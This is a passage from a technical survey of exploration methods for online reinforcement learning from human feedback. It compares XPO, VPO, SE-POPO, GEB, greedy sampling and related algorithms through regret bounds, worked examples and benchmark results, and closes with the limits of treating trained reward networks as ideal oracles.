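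Xie and colleagues describe the focus of the 2025 published version as "purely theoretical", but their May 2024 preprint included an experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, each using a large batch of comparisons judged by another model. With the same amount of data, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for DPO, and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, compared with 24.9 for DPO. After the first iteration, XPO was slightly behind on both. They caution that scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, which is more than either gain.

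### Value-incentivised and self-exploring methods

Two other groups published similar losses in the same week. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fit the reward by maximising

$$\log\text{-likelihood}(r) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[V_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[r(x,a)\big]\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is a fixed calibration policy. By the algebra above, this lowers the log-probability of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, so the bonus matches XPO's on average if $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy. The method, VPO, draws both responses in a duel from the current policy, whereas XPO draws one from the reference policy. With the opposite sign, the bonus makes the learner pessimistic, which suits a fixed dataset.

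Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, also start from a reward fit with an optimism term and rewrite it as a loss on the policy. Their method, SELM, adds the same term as XPO. They report consistent improvements on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using little extra computation.

The theory behind these methods is narrower than XPO's. According to Xie and colleagues, SELM has no proven bound on the number of comparisons it needs, and VPO's online bound covers only linear contextual bandits and grows exponentially with $1/\beta$.

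### The exponential dependence on the reward range

XPO's bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Increasing $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about nine million.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute the problem to comparing responses against those of the reference policy. If the reference policy is poor, nearly every response from a trained policy wins, so the comparisons provide little information about which of two good responses is better. P2R's fixed baseline trajectory causes the same difficulty.

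The SE-POPO algorithm replaces the opponent as training proceeds. It divides training into about $R_{\max}$ intervals and, within each one, draws the second response from a fixed sampler policy $\pi_{\text{sam}}$. The sampler is the reference policy in the first interval and the policy produced by the previous interval after that.

Within an interval, SE-POPO adds to the DPO log-likelihood a bonus proportional to the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler:

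$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; b\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)\right].$$

A win rate can't exceed 1, so raising an implied reward gap from 5 to 10 increases the win rate by less than one percentage point. In XPO, the same change in the gap could raise the optimistic value by nearly 5.

The proof uses an inequality for any response $a$ that is at most 1 unit better than its opponent $b$. If $a^*$ is the best response, then

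$$r^*(a^*) - r^*(a) \le 20\,R_{\max}\big[\mathbb{P}(a^*\succ b) - \mathbb{P}(a\succ b)\big].$$

A small loss in win rate therefore means a small loss in reward when the sampler is of similar quality. The inequality doesn't apply when the sampler is much weaker, but the best response then wins almost every duel, so a policy that nearly matches the best response's win rate must be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. Using that policy as the next sampler and repeating this about $R_{\max}$ times produces a sampler good enough for the inequality to apply.

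The resulting number of comparisons is of order $d R_{\max}^7\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of rewards and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in plain reward. For $R_{\max}=10$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is $10^7$, compared with about $2\times10^{17}$ for $e^{4R_{\max}}$. The main theorem assumes win probabilities that are linear in $d$ features, a very small $\beta$ and an optimal policy at a bounded Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy. Like XPO's theorem, it also assumes exact optimisation. An appendix extends the theorem to more general classes.

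Chen and colleagues ran a simpler version because the gradient of the full bonus requires new responses from the policy at every step, which was too slow. They dropped the part that depends on $a$, leaving a term that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, as XPO does with the reference policy's responses. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most a multiple of $\beta$.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations with each method:

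| | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out training prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 score | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The two win rates use the same reward model used to label the training data, and Chen and colleagues consider them the more relevant test. The methods differ by about one point at most on these win rates. AlpacaEval 2, which shows a larger gain, uses a different judge. The exploring methods also write slightly longer responses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus. None of these experiments varies the reward range, so they don't test the main theoretical claim.

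Chen and colleagues separately tested the choice of opponent using plain DPO, drawing the second response from either the current policy or the reference policy. After two iterations, both versions had win rates of about 87% against the initial model. After three, the win rate was 91.2% with the current policy as the opponent and 89.4% with the reference policy, which fits the argument that a weak opponent eventually stops being informative.

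### Optimism that collects the wrong comparisons

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) use a three-action example to show that the exponential factor in XPO's bound is not an artefact of the proof. Action $a_0$ has a reward of 0, $a_1$ has the maximum reward $r_{\max}$, and $a_2$ has $r_{\max}-2$. The reference policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ probability $1/\kappa$ each and otherwise plays $a_0$.

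If $\kappa$ is large, the second response will probably be $a_0$ for a long time. The good actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ both beat $a_0$ in nearly every duel, so the fit gives both the maximum reward and the policy chooses between them at random. The bonus doesn't help because it also favours high rewards for both. To tell them apart, the learner needs a duel between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which can occur only when the reference policy plays a good action.

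Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64, the policy falls short by at least 0.01 in every round after the first, up to round $\min\{\kappa, e^{r_{\max}}/2\}$. For $r_{\max}=10$ and $\kappa = 10{,}000$, that is 10,000 rounds. The shortfall can be much larger than 0.01. At $\beta=0.1$, choosing between the two actions at random falls short by about 0.93. The result holds for every $\alpha>0$. It applies to XPO as stated because XPO also compares each new response with one from the reference policy. It is consistent with XPO's theorem, which allows a number of comparisons exponential in the reward range.

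VPO has a different problem, which Li and Yan show with another three-action example. Action $a_0$ has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy plays $a_0$ more than half the time. Suppose the first duel doesn't include $a_0$. The bonus is largest when the action the calibration policy plays most has a low estimated reward, so the fit gives $a_0$ a reward of zero and one of the others the maximum. The learner is optimistic about how $a_1$ and $a_2$ compare with $a_0$, but it draws both responses from its current policy, so it keeps comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$.

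If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is at least 3, then with probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls short by at least 1/2 until round $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$. For $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is about 11,000 rounds. The result applies to VPO's sampling rule but not to XPO's. It also requires a condition on the calibration policy that a uniform policy would not meet.

Li and Yan's alternative compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and uses the current policy as the calibration policy for the next update. As in SE-POPO, the opponent improves during training. Under an assumption that limits how much the reference policy disagrees with human preferences, the regret is of order

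$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

times a polynomial in the number of actions, the reward range and $\log T$. The exponent is 1/2 at $\beta=0$ and about 0.52 at $\beta=0.1$. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate in $T$ is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors.

The theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of actions. The bound is polynomial in the length of that list, so it is useless when the list contains every possible response to a prompt. The main text contains no experiments, so evidence that the method works on a language model would have to come from elsewhere.

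### Does the bonus favour familiar responses?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (ICLR 2026) that existing bonuses push the policy towards responses that the reference policy already produces. They analyse a reward fit whose bonus is $V_r(x)$, with no average reward subtracted. Adding 1 to every reward raises this bonus by 1 but changes no comparison, so the bonus can't favour one set of reward gaps over another. Li and colleagues prove that fitting the reward with or without this bonus leads to the same policies.

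The same construction does worse with other penalties. If the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which swaps the two policies, replaces the usual one in the objective, the bonus becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

This is highest when the policy equals the reference policy. It is XPO's added term with the opposite sign, and in the earlier example it would pull the policy back to giving A 90% of the time.

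The criticism doesn't apply to XPO as stated or to the VPO objective above, because both subtract an average reward, which cancels any shift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses people implemented for XPO, SELM and VPO avoid the problem, and they include these losses as special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

For the usual KL-regularised objective, GEB adds the average of $u(\pi(a\mid x))$ over reference responses, where $u$ is a decreasing function. XPO corresponds to $u = 1-\log\pi$, and the new versions include $u = 2-\pi$ and $u=1/\pi$. Li and colleagues prove that all of them meet a condition they call optimism, which requires that, among responses with the same probability under the current policy, the bonus favours those with a lower reference probability.

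This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the current policy equals the reference policy at the start of training, so rare responses have a low probability under both. If responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the average of $1/\pi$ starts at 3. Moving half a percentage point from A to C lowers it to 2.67, and moving the same amount from C to A raises it to 3.99. This version therefore starts by making C even rarer, while the version with $2-\pi$ moves probability away from A. The condition also ignores the comparisons collected so far, so it treats a rare response that has lost a hundred of them like one that nobody has tried.

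Li and colleagues tested the bonuses on two models over three iterations, with a reward model as the judge. In practice, they computed GEB only on responses that lost, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. The table shows win rates against the model before training:

| Loss, with the usual KL penalty | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
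| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, $u = 2-\pi$ | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| GEB, $u = 1/\pi$ | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GEB, a third version | 79.7% | 75.0% |

Each of the three earlier methods beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. GEB beat DPO on both, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama model, two of the three versions beat DPO's 25.7, scoring 28.3 and 26.1, while the third scored 24.9.

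The gains were larger on mathematics problems chosen to need exploration. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve in two attempts, which left about 12,000. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, this rose from 57.8% with DPO to 64.6–65.8% with GEB. On the 2025 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, it rose from 23.2% to 28.2–29.5%, a gain of about two problems. This is better evidence for exploration than the chat results, because correct answers were rare under the initial model and a program checked them. But they compared GEB only with DPO, so the results don't show whether GEB explores better than XPO.

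## Sampling without an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus makes the training loss harder to minimise, and in the chat experiments it improved results only slightly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner with the KL-regularised objective can do without one. The algorithm treats its current fit as correct, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof relies on the reference policy to produce the responses that a bonus would lead the learner to try, so the guarantee is weak when that policy rarely produces good responses.

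### The greedy algorithm

In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks which is better.
2. It fits a preference function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
3. It computes the optimal KL-regularised policy for that fit, which becomes the current policy.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp(\hat r(a)/\beta)$, where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward. The policy is greedy in that it ignores uncertainty, but it gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

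For general preferences, the target is the equilibrium of a game in which both players pay the KL penalty. The policy must satisfy

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\big(\hat P(a \succ \pi)/\beta\big),$$

where $\hat P(a \succ \pi)$ is the predicted chance that $a$ beats a response drawn from $\pi$. Since $\pi$ is on both sides, Wu and colleagues repeatedly insert the current policy on the right until it stops changing. This converged in their experiments, which used $\beta$ = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. It can fail for smaller values. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, small deviations from the equilibrium shrink only if $\beta$ is above about 0.29, so a weaker penalty needs a different solver.

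For both kinds of preferences, the regret is of order $e^{1/\beta}\, d \log(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)$ with high probability, where $d$ is the eluder dimension and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a fixed dataset, the learner fits once and returns the policy that is optimal under that fit, without needing FREEHAND's search for the worst reward function. The number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows as $1/\varepsilon$, whereas the previous bound for general preferences grew as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number is also proportional to a coverage coefficient, which is about 1 if the reference policy produced both responses in each pair.

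### Why the data cover every candidate policy

The first part of the proof shows that small errors in the reward reduce the regularised objective very little. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, the shortfall of any policy $\pi$ is exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which grows with the square of a small error. For two responses that the optimal policy chooses equally often, an error of $e$ in the reward gap causes a shortfall of about $e^2/(8\beta)$, or 0.00125 when $\beta = 1$ and $e = 0.1$. The same error could lead a learner that maximises plain reward to pick the wrong response and lose up to 0.1.

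The second part compares policies. The constant of proportionality in the optimal policy is an average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over reference responses, so it lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. Every candidate policy therefore satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

The probabilities that any two candidates assign to a response differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$. So if a fit has a small squared error on data from one candidate, its squared error under another is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times as large.

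Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, turn this into a bound without the eluder dimension. After $t$ rounds, the fit's average squared error under the past policies is of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)/t$. The current policy is within the same factor of all of them, so its shortfall also shrinks as $1/t$, and adding this up over $T$ rounds gives a factor of $\log T$. For numerical rewards, the regret is of order

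$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta}\, \log T\, \log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|T}{\delta},$$

and they extend the result to both kinds of preferences. Wu and colleagues add up confidence widths instead, which is why their bound contains the eluder dimension, although the algorithm never computes a width.

The comparison version also explores through its second response, which it draws from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues' regret counts only the greedy policy, so these draws add no regret, though they would under the Bradley-Terry definition given at the start. The version for numerical rewards samples only from the greedy policy, so its exploration comes from the bounded ratio alone.

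### How the constant grows

For rewards between 0 and $R$, the largest possible ratio is $\exp(R/\beta)$. The table uses $R = 1$. Its third column gives $4e^{2/\beta+1}/\beta$, the factor that multiplies $d\log(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)$ in Wu and colleagues' detailed proof for the Bradley-Terry model. The last column shows when the bound falls below the maximum possible regret of 2 per round, for the class of $2^{100}$ networks with $\delta = 0.05$ and an eluder dimension of only 1.

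| $\beta$ | $\exp(1/\beta)$ | Factor in the proof | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | $5\times10^{10}$ | $3\times10^{12}$ |
| 0.05 | 485 million | $5\times10^{19}$ | $3\times10^{21}$ |

The factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in the theorem is smaller than the one in the proof. The difference is larger for general preferences because the proof contains $e^{9/\beta}$. The whole factor is then about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

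According to Wang and colleagues, greedy sampling has a better bound than optimism when regularisation is strong and a worse one when it is weak. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

### Rare good responses

In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy gives C a probability of 1%. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the current fit is $f_1$, the greedy policy gives C a probability of about $2\times10^{-11}$. A learner that drew both responses from this policy would try C about once in 20 billion rounds. But the reference policy produces C about once in 100 rounds, so the ten or so duels needed to identify $f_2$ take about 1,000 rounds.

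Now suppose that one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference policy gives the good response probability $p$. The optimal regularised policy plays it with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy plays the good response 69% of the time if the reference policy produces it once in 10,000 draws, but only 2% of the time if the reference policy produces it once in a million. A learner that never finds the one-in-a-million response therefore has almost no regret. But at $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy plays that response 99.8% of the time. If the fitted reward is the same for every response, both draws come from the reference policy, and the learner waits about 500,000 rounds for a duel that includes the good response.

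This example also shows that greedy sampling can't entirely avoid an exponential factor. Let the class contain only the true function and the zero function, and choose $p$ so that the optimal policy plays the good response half the time. Until that response appears in a duel, both functions fit the data equally well, and the likelihood oracle may return the wrong one. The expected regret before the first such duel is about 760 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8.4 million at $\beta = 0.05$. An optimistic learner that could generate the response would try it in the first round.

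Wu and colleagues' experiments don't test this case. They compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods in linear models with six actions and $\beta = 1$. In this setting, no candidate policy changes a response's probability by more than a factor of 2.7. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods.

### Plain reward as the benchmark

Logarithmic regret doesn't contradict the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bounds for ordinary bandits, because it is measured against the optimal regularised policy rather than the best response. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that a response with reference probability 1% has a reward 0.35 higher than all the others. The optimal regularised policy plays it only 25% of the time. A learner that matches this policy has no regularised regret but loses 0.26 units of plain reward per round on average.

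In general, a policy that falls short of the optimum by $s$ on the regularised objective falls short by at most $s + \beta\log(1/p)$ in plain reward, where $p$ is the probability of the best response under the reference policy. If $p = 0.01$, reducing the second term to 0.1 requires $\beta \approx 0.022$, which makes $\exp(1/\beta)$ about $10^{20}$.

One could use a smaller $\beta$ in longer runs. Setting $\beta = 4/\log T$ makes $e^{2/\beta}$ equal to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regularised regret still goes to zero. But the bound on the average loss of plain reward shrinks only as $1/\log T$, so halving it requires squaring the number of rounds, for example from a million to a trillion.

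Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential factor with a stronger assumption. In their model, each response has $d$ features and the outcome of a duel depends on a bilinear function of the two feature vectors, which allows cycles. They assume that the features are well covered, with a constant $C_{\min}$ that depends on the available actions. For any strongly convex penalty, the regret of greedy sampling is then at most of order

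$$\min\Big\{ \frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\, C_{\min}},\; d^2\sqrt{\frac{T}{C_{\min}}} \Big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term doesn't contain $\beta$, so it remains valid as the penalty disappears. In their proof, the penalty bounds the shortfall by the squared estimation error, while without it the bound is linear in the error.

### Other divergences

The bounded ratio depends on the choice of penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (ICML 2026), replace the KL divergence with a general f-divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))]$ for a convex function $g$ with $g(1)=0$. The optimal policy becomes

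$$\pi_r(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\; h\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $h$ is the inverse of the derivative $g'$ and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the usual KL penalty, $h$ is an exponential. The theory also covers the forward KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a mixture of KL and chi-squared, but not total variation or chi-squared alone.

The mixture greatly reduces the largest possible ratio. If a very rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the KL penalty lets the optimal policy raise that response's probability by a factor of nearly 22,000, while the mixture allows a factor of only about 5. With the mixture, data from the reference policy cover every candidate well, but the optimal policy chooses a good response with a reference probability of 1% only about 5% of the time.

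Their first algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and adds an optimistic bonus to the fitted reward. Its regret is of order $(C_g/\beta)\, d\log(|\mathcal{F}|T/\delta)$, where $C_g$ is 1 for KL, below 1 for the mixture and at least 1 for forward KL. The bound has no separate exponential factor for the KL penalty, but the learner must compute confidence widths, which greedy sampling does not require.

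The second algorithm avoids these widths by sampling in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,h'((\hat r(a)-\lambda)/\beta)$. The derivative $h'$ is large where a small error in the reward would change the policy most. In slightly more than half of the rounds, the learner shifts one draw towards responses with high fitted rewards and the other towards those with low fitted rewards. It then fits the reward by weighted maximum likelihood.

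This rule guarantees that the final shortfall shrinks as $1/T$ once $T$ is large enough. The proof expands the objective around the true parameter, so it does not bound how long the learner takes to get close to that parameter. With the KL penalty, $h'$ equals $h$ and the sampling rule starts from the greedy policy. In the three-response example with $f_1$ as the fit, the learner would try C only about once in nine billion rounds, because neither draw comes from the reference policy.

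In simulations with linear rewards and ten actions, the derivative rule did better than the optimistic rule, and greedy sampling was competitive with both. The mixture gave smaller shortfalls than KL alone, but this comparison is biased toward the mixture. Each shortfall is measured against a different optimum, and the mixture's stronger penalty keeps its optimum closer to the reference policy.

### Sampling from the computed policy

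Greedy sampling still requires fitting a reward function by maximum likelihood and sampling from the resulting policy. For a language model, that policy's normalizing constant is infeasible to compute.

Rejection sampling can draw from the KL-regularized policy without computing its normalizing constant exactly. The learner draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(a)/\beta)$. The number of draws per accepted response is about the largest ratio of the regularized policy to the reference policy. For rewards in $[0,1]$, this ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so the same factor that affects how much data the learner needs can also affect how much computation it needs.

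Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much of this cost is unavoidable. Their learner receives numerical rewards, not comparisons, although they say that their main algorithms readily extend to comparisons. They count reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model. The key quantity is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy,

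$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,a}\; \frac{\pi^*_\beta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

It is about 100 in the three-response example if $f_2$ is true.

Coverage isn't necessary for learning from few rewards, since XPO's bound doesn't depend on it. Foster and colleagues prove that it is necessary for fast computation. In their lower bound, rewards differ by at most 1 and there are at least $\beta^{-3}$ features. An algorithm must then either query rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

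$$\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, the second term is about 22,000. The construction has a single good response, which the reference policy rarely produces. The learner can keep sampling from the reference policy until that response appears, or it can search for a parameter whose policy favours the response, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features. An optimistic learner can identify an untested response as worth trying, but it still has to generate that response.

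### Spanner sampling and the limits of training-time changes

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly matches this limit for linear softmax policies, which are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp(\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle/\beta)$. A language model has this form if training changes only its last layer. The algorithm has two phases:

- **Building the spanner.** The learner draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy. It queries rewards only when the feature difference of a pair is poorly covered by the pairs already chosen. The chosen set stays small however many pairs the learner draws.
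- **Exploring.** The learner fits the reward by least squares and draws one response from the reference policy. It draws the other by rejection sampling from the policy for the fitted reward, with the predicted reward gap set to zero wherever the feature difference is still poorly covered.

Without the second phase's cutoff, an error in the fit could give an untested response an enormous weight, and rejection sampling could take far more than $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws.

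For an accuracy of $\varepsilon \le \beta$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses on the order of $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ reward queries and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}d^4/(\beta^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C_{\mathrm{cov}} = 100$, this is about 10,000 reward queries and a trillion samples. The algorithm is efficient in theory, but this bound is far too large for a practical language model.

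SpannerSampling uses extra computation at inference time, when it generates responses, to decide which ones to query. Methods such as XPO, which Foster and colleagues call proper, instead change the training loss and draw every response from a policy in the class. The randomised exponential time hypothesis says that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for logical satisfiability. Under this hypothesis, Foster and colleagues prove that no proper algorithm can match SpannerSampling's kind of guarantee by learning from a number of rewards polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ while also running in time polynomial in $d$, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. So if the hypothesis is true, no efficient procedure can carry out XPO's exact minimisation in general, even for linear softmax policies.

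The proof encodes a logical formula in the features. Almost every policy in the class keeps producing an uninformative response, and finding one that doesn't requires nearly solving the formula. Greedy sampling is also proper, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because the number of comparisons it needs can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$.

For long responses, even the coverage coefficient can be enormous. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is $2^{100}$. A second algorithm explores token by token and depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token, which is 2 here. It assumes that the optimal policy has the linear softmax form at every token, which linear rewards for whole responses don't guarantee. Foster and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say that extending it to nonlinear policies is perhaps the most important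 open question.

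## Do gradient-trained reward networks behave like the assumed oracles?

Greedy sampling, XPO and FALCON all require the learner to fit a function to data, which in practice usually means training a network by stochastic gradient descent. Qin and Zhang say that standard machine learning libraries can implement regression oracles. A library will always return some network, but depending on the algorithm, the theorems also assume that this network has nearly the lowest loss in its class, predicts well on data that the learner's own choices produced, keeps its total error low on a stream of comparisons, or gives accurate probabilities as well as correct rankings. Support for these assumptions is incomplete. Recent experiments with reward models trained online report win rates, accuracy or loss, but not the error that appears in the regret bounds.

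### Finding the lowest loss

Finding the best fit can be hard even for a network with two hidden units. Take two ReLU units that share their weights $w$, so that the network computes

$$f_w(x) = \max(0,\langle w,x\rangle) + \max(0,-\langle w,x\rangle) = |\langle w,x\rangle|.$$

Given a group of people and a list of trios, it is NP-hard to split the group into two teams so that no trio ends up entirely on one team. This becomes a regression problem with one example for each person, with a 1 in that person's position and 0 elsewhere, and one example for each trio, with a 1 in all three members' positions. Every label is 1.

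If a valid split exists, weights of 1 for one team and −1 for the other fit every label exactly, because the weights of each trio add up to 1 or −1. Conversely, any weights with a total squared error below 1/4 give a valid split. Each person's weight must then have an absolute value above 1/2, and its sign gives the team. If all three members of a trio were on the same team, their weights would add up to more than 3/2 in absolute value, and the squared error for that trio alone would exceed 1/4. A procedure that always came close to the lowest loss in this class would therefore solve the team problem.

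Assuming realizability doesn't make the problem easier, since the labels come from a member of the class whenever a valid split exists. But the argument relies on adversarially chosen inputs, so it doesn't show how hard it is to fit a reward model to ordinary prompts. It also requires the fitted function to belong to the class. If the network can add a constant to its output, it can predict 1 everywhere, which makes the problem trivial.

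Larger networks are often easier to fit for much the same reason. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that a wide enough network can match any labels on a finite set of inputs. For comparisons, this makes the lowest loss a bad target. Suppose that one response beats another 73% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.46 on MinMaxDB's scale from −1 to 1. A network that perfectly fits the result of a single duel predicts an advantage of 1 or −1, and its expected squared distance from the true advantage is 0.79, compared with 0.21 for predicting a tie.

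The theorems avoid overfitting by limiting the size of the class, usually through $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ or a covering number. A class that can match any $T$ labels is too large for these limits to help, although the trained network may still predict well on new pairs. Stopping training early or penalising large weights is a common and sensible way to prevent overfitting, but the resulting network is not the maximum-likelihood fit that the theorems assume.

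### Refitting as the data grow

A learner that collects comparisons in stages can start each new fit from the previous network or from random weights. Starting from the previous network, called a warm start, takes less compute but can produce a worse network.

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) trained an image classifier on part of the CIFAR-10 dataset until it converged, then on all of it. This warm-started network did significantly worse on new images than one trained on the full dataset from random weights. The difference was smaller when the first round already included most of the data. Shrink-and-perturb, which scales down all the weights and adds a little noise before training resumes, eliminated the difference.

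This matters less for FALCON than for MinMaxDB. Over a million rounds with doubling epochs, FALCON can train every network from scratch, and a single pass through all of its datasets covers only about a million examples. An online learner that retrained from scratch after every round would have to process about 500 billion examples, so in practice it has to keep updating the same network.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) showed this effect in experiments based on the image datasets MNIST and ImageNet. The published version, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), concludes that standard methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network. *Spectral Collapse Drives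 Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) found that, before this failure, the loss surface loses its directions of meaningful curvature at the start of a new task, and gradient descent becomes ineffective.

Similar problems affect policies, which matters for algorithms that assume an RL oracle. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examines plasticity loss in agents that learn from data produced by their current policy. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of long training by comparing policies first trained on a fixed dataset for 250,000 to 2 million gradient steps. The policies performed about equally well at the end of this stage, but those trained longer had fewer active units, and policies with fewer active units improved less during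 later online training.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. Too much supervised fine-tuning made the output distributions overconfident, and reinforcement learning then improved the models less. The usual measures of fine-tuning, such as validation accuracy, don't show whether reinforcement learning can still improve a model. A repair applied after fine-tuning restored the gains.

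None of these experiments involved training a reward model on a stream of comparisons, and the tasks in continual-learning experiments probably change more abruptly than the responses of a gradually improving language model. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a network's error will keep falling just because its dataset keeps growing.

### Regret bounds for networks on a stream

Deb and colleagues prove the kind of bound that MinMaxDB needs from an online oracle. Their network takes one gradient step after each example, and its total squared loss exceeds that of the best network in hindsight by order $\log T$. An earlier analysis of wide networks gave order $\sqrt{T}$. With SquareCB's rule for choosing actions, the new result improves the bandit regret bound from order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the contexts.

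The network's width must be polynomial in $T$, and its gradients on the $T$ inputs must be linearly independent by a fixed margin. The second condition fails if the learner repeats an input, for example by asking two people about the same pair of responses.

The proof uses a property called quadratic growth, which means that the loss rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from the nearest minimum. Wide networks have this property but also have many minima. Deb and colleagues therefore add a small random term to the predictions, which leaves a single minimum. The resulting bound has the form

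$$\text{regret} \;\le\; O(\log T) + \epsilon T + 2\,\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(y_t, f_\theta(x_t)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is small when the network is wide. The last term disappears if some network in the allowed range fits every label.

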